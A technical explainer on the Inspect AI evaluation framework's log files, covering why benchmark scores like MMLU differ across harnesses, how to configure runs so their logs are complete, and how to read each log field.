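# Inspect evaluation logs as documentation of AI tests

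## What Inspect is and why evaluations need a record

Inspect is open-source software for testing AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, released it in May 2024. Such a test is called an *evaluation* and consists of a set of tasks for a model and a rule for scoring its answers or actions. Each time Inspect runs an evaluation, it writes a *log*, a file containing the model's name, the settings, the questions, the answers and the scores. Most evaluation results reach the public as a number in a table, which can badly mislead readers who don't know how the testers arrived at it.

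The language model LLaMA 65B, which Meta released in 2023, has reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 per cent on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the use of two different *evaluation harnesses*. A harness is the software that runs an evaluation from the first prompt to the final score.

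The problem surfaced in 2023 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of models. Users noticed that LLaMA's score there was far below the one in Meta's own paper. According to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the company looked for the cause by running the same questions through three programs: the code of the Berkeley team that created MMLU; HELM, a harness from Stanford University; and lm-evaluation-harness, from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used. All three showed the model five solved examples before each question, and their prompts differed only in small ways. For instance, EleutherAI's left out the line that names the subject and put the word "Choices" above the options. The programs differed more in what they counted as the model's answer.

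| Program | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B | GPT-NeoX 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Berkeley code | Whichever of the letters A to D the model finds most probable | 63.6 | 55.8 | 26.2 |
| HELM | The text the model actually produces, which must be the right letter | 63.7 | 57.1 | 25.6 |
| EleutherAI harness, January 2023 | Whichever full answer, letter and wording together, the model finds most probable | 48.8 | 52.7 | 33.3 |

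Under the Berkeley rule, a model scores a point if it gives the right letter a higher probability than the other three, even if some unrelated word is more probable still. HELM gives no point in that case. EleutherAI's rule uses the probability of a whole sentence instead. It scored LLaMA 65B about 15 points lower than the other two rules did and GPT-NeoX 20B about seven points higher, so no fixed correction converts one rule's scores into another's. Falcon 40B beat LLaMA 65B under EleutherAI's rule but lost to it under the other two.

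Hugging Face concluded that the words "MMLU results" give almost no information about whether two scores are comparable, and argued for shared, open harnesses as the remedy. Shared harnesses solve only part of the problem, because their code can change. The 48.8 came from lm-evaluation-harness, which is shared and open, but contributors then rewrote its MMLU code to match the original. "MMLU, run with lm-evaluation-harness" can therefore refer to two procedures with very different results. Anyone comparing such scores also needs to know the version, and Hugging Face did publish the exact revision of each program it had used.

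Three years later, testers still leave out much of this information. Batzner and colleagues have gathered more than 200,000 results from papers, leaderboards and harness logs. In 98 per cent of the rows, the platform that served the model is missing or marked as unknown, even though the same model can give different outputs on different platforms. Their collection depends on what people chose to share, so the figure may not hold for the whole field.

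Settings alone would not always be enough. Batzner and colleagues also reran fourteen HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the results with the official ones, question by question. On one reasoning test, the Pythia models' official answers were blank and each scored zero, while the rerun produced real text and low scores above zero. The researchers attribute the blanks to a fault in how the models were served. Readers need the individual answers to distinguish such a zero from a weak model's score, because the two look the same in a table of averages.

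### The parts of an evaluation

The tutorial in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, the framework's online guide, includes a small test of computer-security advice. One of its questions is how to store passwords securely in the database of a login system. The expected answer is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt. (Hashing scrambles a password irreversibly; salt is random data that makes identical passwords come out different.)

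Each such question is a *sample*. It has an input, which goes to the model, and usually a target, which is the ideal answer or some guidance for grading. The samples together form the *dataset*.

The *solver* is the procedure that turns an input into an answer. Here it tells the model that it is a security expert who should reply in a few words, then calls the model once. A more elaborate solver could let the model search the web, read what it found and search again before answering the password question. A model that works over many turns with tools in this way is called an *agent*. The tutorial's own example of an agent runs commands inside an isolated Linux machine until it finds a hidden string of text or reaches a limit on the number of messages. The final answer doesn't show how the agent succeeded, so a reviewer who wants to know needs its *transcript*, the whole sequence of messages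 and tool calls.

The *scorer* grades the answer. For multiple-choice questions, it can simply compare letters. In the security test, the answer "Use bcrypt, with a separate salt for each user" matches the target in meaning but shares few of its words, so the test uses a model to judge whether the two agree. By default, this grader is the model under test, but a tester can name another. The tutorial's sample command, for example, has a Google model grade an OpenAI model. Either choice is legitimate, but they are different measurements, and a reader can't tell from the score which one was used.

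A dataset, solver and scorer make up a *task*, the unit that Inspect runs. A tester can run a task for several *epochs*, or passes over the dataset. With four epochs, the model attempts the password question four times, which helps because language models often answer the same question differently on different tries. A rule called the *reducer* combines the scores from these attempts. It usually averages them, so three right answers out of four give that sample a score of 0.75. A reducer that takes the best attempt would give it 1.

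A *metric* is a number computed over the scores of all samples. The most common is accuracy, the average score, often reported with its standard error, which estimates how far the average might move with a different draw of similar questions. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, its accuracy is 70 per cent and the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100. The standard error covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so it would not have accounted for the effect of using different procedures to test LLaMA 65B on the same questions.

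The name of a metric may not specify how it was calculated. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. To calculate it, people divide the model's total prediction error by the length of the text and take the exponential of the result, but they count length in different units. Batzner and colleagues give the perplexity of Llama-2-7B on a standard set of Wikipedia articles as 5.47 with length in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 8.79 with length in words, although the total error is the same in both calculations.

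All of these choices can still change after somebody has written a task. *Tasks*, a chapter in the UK AI Security Institute's manual, has a version of the security test in which the instructions to the model, the instructions to the grader and the grader itself are all parameters. A tester can change them from the command line without editing the source code. Command-line options can also override most of what the code specifies, including the solver, the number of epochs and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Because these settings can differ between runs, "Security guide, 70 per cent" would have the same defect as "MMLU, 48.8 per cent", and a copy of the code is a poor substitute for a record of the run.

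Inspect writes the log automatically, by default to a folder called "logs" alongside the tester's files. The log file's *header* contains the configuration and the overall results. The rest of the file contains the samples, each with the model's answer and its score.

### Where Inspect came from

J.J. Allaire led the development of Inspect as an engineer at the institute. He had previously worked on RStudio, an editor for the statistical language R, and on the publishing system Quarto. He has since founded Meridian Labs, which now develops Inspect jointly with the institute. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, describes Meridian as an AI evaluation nonprofit. Anthropic has also handed Meridian the development of Petri, its set of alignment tests.

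Inspect uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. Allaire (2024) argued in *Case study* that open source builds trust because independent researchers can review both the platform's methods and its results. They can clearly review the methods, but they can review the results only if the people who ran the tests also release their logs, which the licence does not require.

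The UK government announced the release of Inspect on 10 May 2024, but programmers could install it some weeks earlier. The government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) announces that the software is available "today (Friday 10 May)", and the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* also gives May. Other sources give April. The blog index in the institute's *Updates on AISI's work* dates the post on open-sourcing Inspect to 21 April 2024, and Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) gives the same month. The April date is consistent with the release history in the institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), which lists the first versions of the package on 3 April and version 0.3.2 on 21 April.

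At first Inspect was mainly a kit for building tests. On 13 November 2024 the institute added Inspect Evals, a collection of finished tests it had built with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire named two of the difficulties testers face. One was a "lack of shared standards of measurement", and the other was duplicated work, since organisations had each been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks with little outside review. The LLaMA affair is a fair example of the problems this causes. The collection began with dozens of evaluations and now has more than 200.

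The Engineering Playbook followed on 18 June 2026. It is a public guide to the infrastructure the institute has built around its tests, such as secure places to run untrusted code and ways to audit and pay for calls to commercial models. Inspect is the part that runs the evaluations. When the playbook came out, more than 240 people had contributed code to Inspect.

Inspect still changes quickly. The package is labelled "beta", and ten new versions came out between 3 and 26 September 2026. Most updates probably do not affect scores, but some can, as EleutherAI's correction to its MMLU code did. A tester who does not know which version ran cannot rule out such a change.

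### A tool, a file format and a standard

Writing about AI evaluations often confuses three things: a program that runs evaluations, such as Inspect; the log file in which it records them; and the rules on what has to be disclosed about them.

Inspect is a tool that runs AI tests, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it as one. It also standardises how people write tests, because everyone who uses it works with the same building blocks. The UK government expected its release to allow "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world", and *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, calls Inspect an effort "to standardize NLP evaluations" (NLP is natural language processing). However, two groups using Inspect can still run the same task with different graders and prompts, and publish only an accuracy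 figure.

An Inspect log is a file in one of two formats. *inspect log*, the UK AI Security Institute's manual page for the commands that read logs, describes them as "eval", a compact binary format that has been the default since version 0.3.46 (November 2024), and JSON, a plain-text format that most programming languages can read. Testers get the same log object from either. Because the storage varies, the Institute urges programmers to open logs through Inspect's own functions instead of reading the JSON directly, so in practice the software defines the format. Other harnesses save results in their own formats, and Batzner and colleagues describe those of Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness as mutually incompatible.

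A reporting standard would set out what testers must disclose, whatever program they use. A file format cannot ensure disclosure by itself, because fields can stay empty. The common format that Batzner and colleagues designed for evaluation results has a field for the temperature setting, but it requires very few fields so that it can accept old and incomplete results. Across the 31 source formats in their collection, on average only 23 per cent of records include the temperature. An Inspect log is more complete because the program fills it in automatically during the run, but it discloses nothing if it stays on a private server.

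A format can become a *de facto* standard without a rule requiring it, if enough people use it that others may have to follow to be understood. Inspect has some of the support this would take. By November 2024, its contributors already included other governments' AI safety institutes and leading AI companies. Whether its log has become a reporting standard in this sense is an open question that can't be settled by counting Inspect's users. It depends on how many of them publish their logs and whether anyone objects when they don't.

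## Running an evaluation so that its log is complete

Inspect fills in most of a log automatically, but some of the contents depend on what the tester does before the run, and a few omissions can't be fixed afterwards. This section uses a longer version of the security test from the UK AI Security Institute's tutorial as an example. It has 50 questions, the model attempts each one four times, and a second model grades each answer. One run takes 400 model calls if none fails, 200 for the answers and 200 for the grades.

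The questions are in a file called `security_advice.json`, with an entry like this for each:

```json
{"id": "password-storage",
 "input": "How should a login system store its users' passwords?",
 "target": "salted hashes from a strong algorithm, e.g. Argon2 or bcrypt"}
```

The task itself is a short Python file:

```python
from inspect_ai import Task, task
from inspect_ai.model import GenerateConfig
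from inspect_ai.solver import generate, system_message
from inspect_ai.scorer import model_graded_fact
from inspect_ai.dataset import json_dataset

@task
def security_advice():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("security_advice.json"),
        solver=[system_message("expert.txt"), generate()],
        scorer=model_graded_fact(),
        epochs=4,
        version=1,
        tags=["security"],
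        metadata={"question_author": "j.smith"},
        config=GenerateConfig(
            temperature=0.5, max_tokens=1000, reasoning_effort="none"
        ),
        message_limit=10,
        token_limit=20_000,
        time_limit=300,
    )
```

This command runs it:

```bash
inspect eval security_advice.py \
    --model openai/gpt-6-luna \
    --model-role grader="{model: google/gemini-2.5-pro, temperature: 0.0}" \
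    --cost-limit 0.05 --model-cost-config prices.yaml \
    --tags final --metadata purpose=release-check \
    --log-model-api
```

The file `expert.txt` contains the instructions to the model under test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The grader is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the tester forgot the line that names the grader, GPT-6 Luna would grade its own answers and the run would still finish normally. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists a safeguard, added in version 0.3.259 in August, that lets a task require a separate grader.

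The test needs only a dataset, a solver, a scorer and a model to run. Most of the other lines are there for people who read the log later.

### Identifying the questions and the code

**Sample identifiers.** If dataset entries have no `id`, Inspect numbers them in order. This works as long as the order never changes. After a shuffle, sample 17 might be the password question in one run and a question about cookies in the next, so a reader who compares sample 17 across the two logs will unknowingly compare different questions.

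Inspect also uses the identifiers to match finished samples when a tester resumes an interrupted run. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, Inspect does not reuse numbered samples if it detects that the task called the dataset's shuffle function. It can't detect shuffling done another way, such as by a script that reorders the file beforehand.

The warning sign in a log is plain numbers as identifiers together with a flag showing that the data was shuffled. In logs from versions before 0.3.221 (May 2026), the flag misses shuffles made while Inspect was loading a dataset from Hugging Face. Before version 0.3.258 (August 2026), automatic numbers for such datasets could also follow the shuffled order, and without a fixed seed nobody could reproduce them. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that this silently corrupted some resumed runs. A name like "password-storage"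 avoids the problem because it stays with its question when the order changes.

**Task version.** The line `version=1` records which edition of the test ran. If the tester corrects six of the 50 target answers because they are out of date, scores from before and after the correction are not comparable, even though the task's name is the same. The tester should therefore raise the version to 2.

Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Task Versioning*, every task in the Inspect Evals collection has a version such as 4-B. The number goes up when results may no longer be comparable with earlier ones, and the letter changes when people have to call the task differently. Only the number appears in the log's version field. Two logs with the same number may not have comparable results, although the institute's *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* says they do. Two testers can run the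 same version with different graders or temperatures, and people may forget to raise the number.

The task version also doesn't cover changes in Inspect itself. The grading function in the example, `model_graded_fact`, used to accept a grade from earlier in the grader's reasoning if the final verdict was a letter that wasn't among the options in the instructions. Since version 0.3.259 it leaves such a sample unscored, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that rescoring old logs may change both the results and the number of samples they are based on. Inspect records its own version number automatically, so the tester doesn't need to record it.

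**Tags** are short labels and **metadata** are named values, and the tester can choose what both contain. The command adds the tag "final" to the "security" tag in the code. Without such labels, a reader with ten logs can't tell a pilot run from the run that produced the published score, or see whether the tester picked the best of ten. The default file names help little because they contain the time, the task and a random-looking identifier, but not the model. Testers who start their runs from Python can pass the same labels as arguments, which the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai* documents.

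For a complete log, the evaluation should run from a clean git commit, with no uncommitted changes. Git keeps the history of a set of files, and a commit is one saved state of them. If the task is in a git repository, Inspect records the repository's address and the current commit. The log doesn't include the source code, so a reader needs the commit to find it. In the example, the commit also fixes the questions and the instructions to the model, because both are in files next to the code.

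This fails if the tester edits `expert.txt` and runs the test without committing the change. The log then points to a version of the file that the model never received. The log does include a "dirty" flag for uncommitted changes or untracked files, according to *inspect_ai.log*, the UK AI Security Institute's reference for the log's fields. The flag shows that something differed from the commit but not what, and if the tester has since changed the file again, nobody can recover the version used in the test from git.

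If git doesn't ignore the `logs` folder, the first run leaves an untracked file there, and every later run would probably count as dirty, making the flag useless. Adding the folder to `.gitignore` should prevent this.

### Fixing the settings and limits

If the tester doesn't set a temperature, the provider's default applies and the log doesn't record its value. A reader two years later would have to find out what the default was on the day of the test. The same goes for the maximum length of an answer and for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. The defaults for both depend on the model.

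The settings in the code may not be the ones that ran, either. The UK AI Security Institute describes four layers of settings, each of which overrides the one before: the task's own definition, changes that another program makes to the task, environment variables, and the command line. Environment variables often come from a file called `.env`. The institute's *Options* explains that Inspect looks for this file in the working folder and then in the folders above. Testers should keep the file out of git because it usually contains secret keys. A forgotten line in it could set the temperature to 0 even though the committed code sets it to 0.5, and the log would record 0.

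Even when a temperature is set, the provider may not receive it. Recent OpenAI models reject a temperature if the request doesn't also set the reasoning effort, so Inspect now drops the temperature in that case and prints a warning. The example sets `reasoning_effort="none"` to avoid this. Support for random seeds is also limited. The UK AI Security Institute's list of command-line options, *inspect eval*, names six providers that accept one, and Anthropic is not among them.

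The model that a name refers to can also change. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute noted that DeepSeek was serving its newer V4.1 Flash model under the retired name `deepseek-v4-flash`. Two logs with that name could therefore describe different models. A dated model name is safer if the provider offers one.

Limits matter most for agents, which can otherwise run for hours without making progress. When a sample reaches a limit, Inspect stops it and scores whatever the model has produced. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* warns that such samples nearly always count as incorrect. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model reached a limit or gave a wrong answer, but the log does, because it records which limit stopped a sample. If a tester sets no limits, a reader can't tell how large a budget the model had, and two agents with the same score may have had very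 different opportunities to reach it.

The four limits in the example measure different things:

- **Messages.** The limit of 10 counts the whole conversation, including instructions and the results of tool calls. The security test needs only three messages. An agent that started with two messages and added two per tool call would have to stop after four calls.
- **Tokens.** By default the limit covers both input and output over the whole sample. An agent sends the earlier conversation again with each call, so most of its budget can go on rereading. Testers can choose to count only output, and a reader needs to know which count applied.
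- **Time.** The limit of 300 seconds includes waiting for a busy provider, so the same model could finish at night and run out of time in the afternoon. A separate "working limit" excludes most waiting. However, it can miss some of the work done during a wait, so the institute advises setting a time limit as well.
- **Cost.** Inspect needs prices for every model in the run and raises an error without them. At the manual's example price for GPT-6 Luna, 50 cents per million output tokens, five cents buys at most 100,000 of them. If the price doubled, the same limit would buy half as many. The tester should therefore commit the price file along with the code.

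### What Inspect logs by default

The default settings keep nearly everything except the raw traffic between Inspect and the model's provider.

| What | Default | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Details of each sample | Included | `--no-log-samples` leaves them out |
| Images and other media | Included | `--no-log-images` leaves them out |
| Raw model calls | First five per model, plus all errors | `--log-model-api` keeps all; `--no-log-model-api` keeps only errors |
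| Finished samples held back before Inspect writes to the file | 10 in most cases; 100 for JSON files on remote storage | `--log-buffer` sets another number |
| Values of program variables in error reports | Left out | `--traceback-locals` includes them |

Turning off sample details loses the most information. The log keeps its settings and overall scores, but a reader can no longer see individual answers. They then can't distinguish a model that got every question wrong from one whose answers came back blank, as happened with the Pythia models on HELM. Images take up a lot of storage, but a reader needs the chart to check a model's description of it. Once Inspect has removed images from a log, it can't restore them.

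By default, Inspect would keep only 10 of the example's 400 raw calls, five for each model. It would still record the messages, settings and output of every call, as the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.event* shows. The raw record adds the exact request sent to the provider and the exact response. A few examples are usually enough to check that the requests had the right form, including whether they contained a temperature. They are less useful for investigating an odd result halfway through a long run, so the example turns on full recording. Since version 0.3.277 (October 2026), Inspect also keeps the provider's identifier for each request even when it doesn't keep the raw call, which may help a tester ask the provider what happened.

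The last setting in the table should normally stay off. Program variables can include the secret keys that testers use to pay for model calls, and a log that contains these keys is unsafe to share.

### File types and storage

An `.eval` file, the default log type, is a compressed archive containing JSON, typically an eighth the size of the plain-text `.json` version. Its main advantage is that a program can read one sample without loading the rest. Inspect's log viewer opens large `.eval` files quickly but can become slow with `.json` files over 50 megabytes.

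Any text editor can open a plain-text `.json` log, although the parsers in web browsers fail on the "not a number" and infinity values that sometimes occur in scores. Compressed files depend more on other software. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute fixed a fault that stopped some builds of Python from reading newer `.eval` files. A tester who wants a log to remain readable for many years might also keep a `.json` copy, and Inspect can convert between the two formats.

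Log size became a serious problem with agents. A language model has no memory between calls, so an agent sends the whole conversation again each time, and Inspect used to store every input in full. If each turn adds 2 kilobytes of text, the first call stores 2 kilobytes, the second 4 and the third 6. After *n* turns the total is 2 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*), or *n*(*n* + 1) kilobytes. A run of 100 turns would take up about 10 megabytes, although the conversation itself is only 200 kilobytes. Doubling the run to 200 turns would roughly quadruple the log's size, to about 40 megabytes.

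Version 0.3.206, released on 15 April 2026, stores each message once, and the record of each call refers to the stored copies. In the example above, the total would then grow by roughly two kilobytes per turn. The same version introduced a more efficient compression method, zstd. The UK AI Security Institute found that the two changes together made logs about ten times smaller on typical agent tests, such as SWE-bench, in which models try to fix faults in real software, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The saving is smaller than the fifty-fold reduction in the simple calculation, probably because the old files were already compressed and stored some large blocks of text only once. The institute reports much greater savings for longer runs.

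Unlike removing images, this change loses no information, because Inspect can rebuild the full inputs from the stored messages. Testers can shrink older logs by converting them, but they then need recent versions of any other programs that read the files, such as version 0.4.22 or later of Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing transcripts. The change saves little space in the security test's logs, because each conversation has only one question and one answer.

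Inspect can also write logs directly to online storage, including Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and Hugging Face. The institute notes that files in Hugging Face's storage buckets can change after upload, and it recommends a separate folder for each shared run so that runs don't overwrite each other.

### Crashes and changes during a run

Every log has a status, which is "started", "success", "cancelled" or "error". By default, a technical error in one sample stops the whole run and sets the status to "error". If the tester presses Ctrl+C, the status is "cancelled". If the computer loses power, Inspect cannot update the file, so the status remains "started".

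Suppose this happens after 137 of the 200 attempts. By default, Inspect writes finished samples to the file in groups of ten, so the file would contain about 130. The rest would be in a temporary database, usually on the same computer. Since version 0.3.206, the command `inspect log recover` can combine the two into a new file. Testers should use it soon, because Inspect eventually deletes old databases.

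A status of "success" doesn't guarantee that all 200 samples finished without error. If testers tell Inspect to continue despite errors, a run can succeed with some samples missing from the score. Testers can also recover a crashed run in a way that marks unfinished samples as stopped by the operator. If every sample then has an outcome, the recovered log has the status "success". A reader should therefore compare the number of samples that finished without error with the number planned, both of which are in the log. Testers can resume an interrupted run instead of leaving samples unfinished.

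People can also change a run while it is in progress. Since version 0.3.260 (August 2026), they can use the command `inspect ctl config` to raise or lower the limits on time, tokens and messages. If a tester sees many samples running out of tokens and doubles the limit from 20,000 to 40,000 per sample after 80 attempts, the final accuracy will mix results obtained under two different limits.

The log's main configuration would still show the limit as 20,000, because Inspect keeps the original settings there. Inspect lists later changes separately, with the old and new values, the time, who made the change and any reason they gave. It has kept this list since version 0.3.250 (July 2026), so the list should include every change made to these limits with the command. From version 0.3.261, the log also records the time, token and message limits that each sample ran under, so a reader can separate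 the two groups and score each one.

Some gaps come from faults in Inspect, and the tester can do little about them except use a recent version. Until April 2026, logs could give the wrong name for models running on vLLM, a program for serving models, because they left out the LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that can change how a model behaves. Until 25 October 2026, if an agent edited an earlier message during a run, the logged copy of what the model had received could change too. On 28 October, the UK AI Security Institute fixed a fault that had let agents' commands go unrecorded in the transcript. A log from before these dates may look complete but be wrong about which model ran, what it read or what it did.

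## Reading a log from model settings to individual samples

An Inspect log can be several gigabytes, so a reviewer normally starts with a small part of it. Inspect can load the header alone, a summary of each sample, or full samples. Each summary includes the question, target, scores and any error, but not the conversation. According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reading the summaries takes orders of magnitude less time than reading every sample in full.

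The command `inspect view` opens a log in a web browser, where a reviewer can click through from the results to any sample. People with hundreds of logs can use the functions in UK AISI's *Log Dataframes*, which produce tables with one row per log, sample, message or event. For a single log, a few lines of Python are enough. These read the header of the security test, with its 50 questions and four attempts at each, and then the third attempt at the password question:

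```python
from inspect_ai.log import read_eval_log, read_eval_log_sample

path = "logs/security_advice.eval"
log = read_eval_log(path, header_only=True)

print(log.status, log.invalidated)
print(log.eval.model, log.eval.model_roles)
print(log.results.total_samples, log.results.completed_samples)

sample = read_eval_log_sample(path, id="password-storage", epoch=3)
```

Without `epoch=3`, the last line would return the first attempt. The header has these main parts:

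| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `status`, `error` | Whether the run finished and, if not, the error that stopped it |
| `eval` | Task, dataset, model, model roles, scorers, limits, package versions and git commit |
| `plan` | The solver's steps and the settings for generating text |
| `results` | Sample counts and metrics |
| `stats` | Start and end times and token use |
| `tags`, `metadata` | The tester's own labels |
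| `config_updates`, `log_updates`, `invalidated` | Changes to settings during the run, later changes to labels, and whether anyone has invalidated samples |

### Status and sample counts

UK AISI advises users to check the status before they analyse any results. A run with the status "success" can still lack samples, so the next thing to check is the sample counts, where "sample" can mean either a question or an attempt at one. For the security test, `eval.dataset.samples` is 50, the number of questions, while `results.total_samples` is 200, the number of attempts. Each scorer's `scored_samples` count is also 50, because Inspect combines the four attempts at each question before it computes the metrics. A reader who compared 200 with 50 might wrongly conclude that 150 samples were missing.

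`completed_samples` counts the attempts that finished without error. It is the number to compare with `total_samples`, except when someone deliberately stops a run early and Inspect drops the attempts still waiting to start. In that case, `total_samples` stays at the planned 200, and `logged_samples` gives the number of attempts in the log. In ordinary logs, `logged_samples` is empty.

A run can also finish but cover only part of the dataset. If the tester ran only the first ten questions, `eval.config.limit` is 10, and a reader who knows that the dataset has 50 questions can see that the score covers a fifth of them. `eval.config.sample_id` lists any questions that the tester picked by name, a selection that would deserve an explanation in a published result.

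### The model and its settings

The field `eval.model` contains the model name that the tester requested, here `openai/gpt-6-luna`, but the fields around it can change what that name refers to. If the tester sent requests to an address other than the provider's usual one, `model_base_url` should show it. A company might route all its requests through its own server, and an outsider could not tell from the log how that server handled them. An empty `model_base_url` does not rule out a different address, because Inspect can also take an address from an environment variable, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model* distinguishes such addresses from those that a user gives explicitly.

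Provider-specific options, some of them very important, are in `model_args`. For example, when the open-weight model Qwen3 runs on the serving program vLLM, `model_args` can include the switch that turns the model's thinking on or off. The general setting for reasoning effort has no effect on some open-weight models.

The header records generation settings, such as the temperature, in two places. `eval.model_generate_config` has the settings attached to the model, and `plan.config` has those for the run's plan. The security test sets its temperature of 0.5 in the task, so that value should appear in `plan.config`. If the two places differ or are both empty, the record of each model call has the settings for that call, and the raw request shows what Inspect sent.

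Reasoning effort needs the most care, because the recorded value may not describe what the model did. UK AISI's *Reasoning* lists several mismatches:

- Nobody can turn off reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5. If a tester sets the effort to "none", Inspect leaves the setting out of the request and the model reasons at its default level, which is medium.
- DeepSeek's V4 Pro currently treats requests for low effort as requests for high effort.
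- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models treat the setting as a maximum and may not reason at all on a question they judge easy.

An empty field defaults to medium for GPT-6 Luna, high for Claude Fable 5 and max for Kimi K3, so a table built from logs with empty fields would compare the models at three different levels. Many providers report the number of reasoning tokens, which is a useful check in all of these cases.

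The grader should appear in `model_roles`, with its own name, address and settings. In the security test, the grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro at a temperature of 0. If no grader is listed there, it may be in the scorer's parameters, because a tester can also name a grader directly in the scorer, which overrides the role. If neither place lists one, GPT-6 Luna graded its own answers. Token use by role, in `stats.role_usage`, is a further check.

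### The task, solver and scorer

Many tasks have parameters, which the log records in two lists. `task_args` includes default values, while `task_args_passed` has only the values the tester supplied. `task_args_passed` is the quicker way to see how a run differed from the standard version of a test, but `task_args` is the safer record because defaults may change in later versions of the code.

The dataset entry lists the dataset's name and location, the number of questions, their identifiers and whether Inspect shuffled them. For the security test, the location is the name of a file on the tester's computer, which doesn't help an outsider who lacks the git repository.

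The solver appears in `plan.steps` as a list of steps with their parameters. The security test has two steps. `system_message` adds the instructions in `expert.txt`, and `generate` calls the model. An agent might appear as a single step with a dozen parameters. The entries for scorers and metrics also list parameters, which can explain why two numbers with the same name differ. For instance, a tester can calculate a standard error that groups questions by subject, because a model that fails one question on a subject is likely to fail the others.

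`eval.packages` records the version of Inspect, which a reader can look up in UK AISI's changelog. Version 0.3.277, from October 2026, fixed a fault in two scorers that compare text, `exact` and `f1`. Before that, they gave any answer a perfect score if the target became empty when Inspect simplified it for the comparison. A log from an earlier version that used either scorer may therefore have inflated results, and the reader can find the affected questions by checking their targets.

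The git commit and its "dirty" flag are in `eval.revision`.

### A single attempt

Suppose that on its third attempt at the password question, GPT-6 Luna gives a poor answer. A simplified version of the record would look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "password-storage",
  "epoch": 3,
  "input": "How should a login system store its users' passwords?",
  "target": "salted hashes from a strong algorithm, e.g. Argon2 or bcrypt",
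  "output": {
    "completion": "Hash them with SHA-256.",
    "stop_reason": "stop"
  },
  "scores": {
    "model_graded_fact": {
      "value": "I",
      "answer": "Hash them with SHA-256.",
      "explanation": "No salt, and SHA-256 is too fast. GRADE: I"
    }
  }
}
```

The value "I" means incorrect and counts as 0, "C" means correct and counts as 1, and "P" means partly correct and counts as 0.5 if the tester allows partial credit. The grader wrote the explanation. A reader who knows something about security can check it against the target and see that the grader was right to reject the answer, because SHA-256 is a fast algorithm and an attacker who steals the database can therefore try billions of guesses.

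People who write their own scorers can leave out the answer and explanation. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* urges them to include both, because otherwise a reader sees only "C" or "I" and not what the scorer compared. It also describes faults that these fields can reveal, such as a scorer failing to find the answer in a long reply or treating "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers. If an attempt is marked incorrect and its answer field is empty, the model's reply may well contain the right answer.

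The sample's `messages` contain the conversation with the model under test, which here consists of the instructions, the question and the answer. The fuller transcript in `events` has an entry for each model call, including the grader's, so this attempt has at least two. By default, the grader receives the question, the target and the final answer, but not the rest of the conversation. This is sensible for the security test, but if an agent made 40 tool calls before reporting success, the grader would judge only the report.

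Each **tool call** has an event with the tool's name, its arguments, the result and any error. By default, Inspect shortens results of more than 16 kilobytes and records in the event how much it cut. If an agent seems to ignore an obvious clue near the middle of a very long file, the model may never have received it. Commands that run inside an isolated machine have their own events. According to the UK AI Security Institute, these kept only 100 lines of output as of May 2026, so the log does not fully record what happened on the machine.

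A sample's errors can appear in two fields. `error` contains the error that ended the attempt, and `error_retries` contains any errors after which Inspect tried again. A retry may repeat the whole attempt, giving the model another chance to answer even if only the grader's connection had failed. A sample with no final error may therefore have needed several attempts.

The `limit` field shows whether the attempt reached a limit on messages, tokens, time or cost. It does not cover the maximum length of a single answer, which is 1,000 tokens in the security test. If GPT-6 Luna reached that length in the middle of a sentence, `limit` would be empty and the only sign would be a `stop_reason` of "max_tokens". A `stop_reason` of "content_filter" indicates a refusal.

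Token use is easy to underestimate. The field `input_tokens` leaves out text that the provider cached from an earlier call and reused at a lower price. If an agent's record has 1,000 input tokens and 9,000 tokens read from the cache, the model's input was 10,000 tokens long. Logs from before version 0.3.282 (19 October 2026) can also understate the totals, because Inspect undercounted calls for which a provider billed several requests.

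### Finding the prompt

The log has no single field for the prompt, because Inspect assembles it from several sources.

| Part of the prompt | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The question | The sample's `input`, with any answer options in `choices` |
| Instructions to the model | Parameters of the solver's steps, or `system_message` in the generation settings |
| Wording that the solver adds | The sample's `messages` |
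| Descriptions of tools | `tools` in the event for each model call |
| The whole input for one call | `input` in the same event |
| Instructions to the grader | The scorer's parameters, or the event for the grader's call |

In the security test, the header would probably show only that the `system_message` step received "expert.txt". The text of that file is in each sample's messages. Similarly, in a multiple-choice test, the dataset has a question and four options, and the solver adds the letters and an instruction to put "ANSWER:" before the choice. Differences as small as the word "Choices" in the MMLU prompts from 2023 would appear in the messages but not in the dataset.

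The same code and question can also produce different prompts in different versions of Inspect. Before version 0.3.278 (9 October 2026), some common solvers moved text after any images when they rewrote a question. A task that put its question before a chart would have sent the chart first. UK AISI warns that scores on such tests may shift when people rerun them with a newer version.

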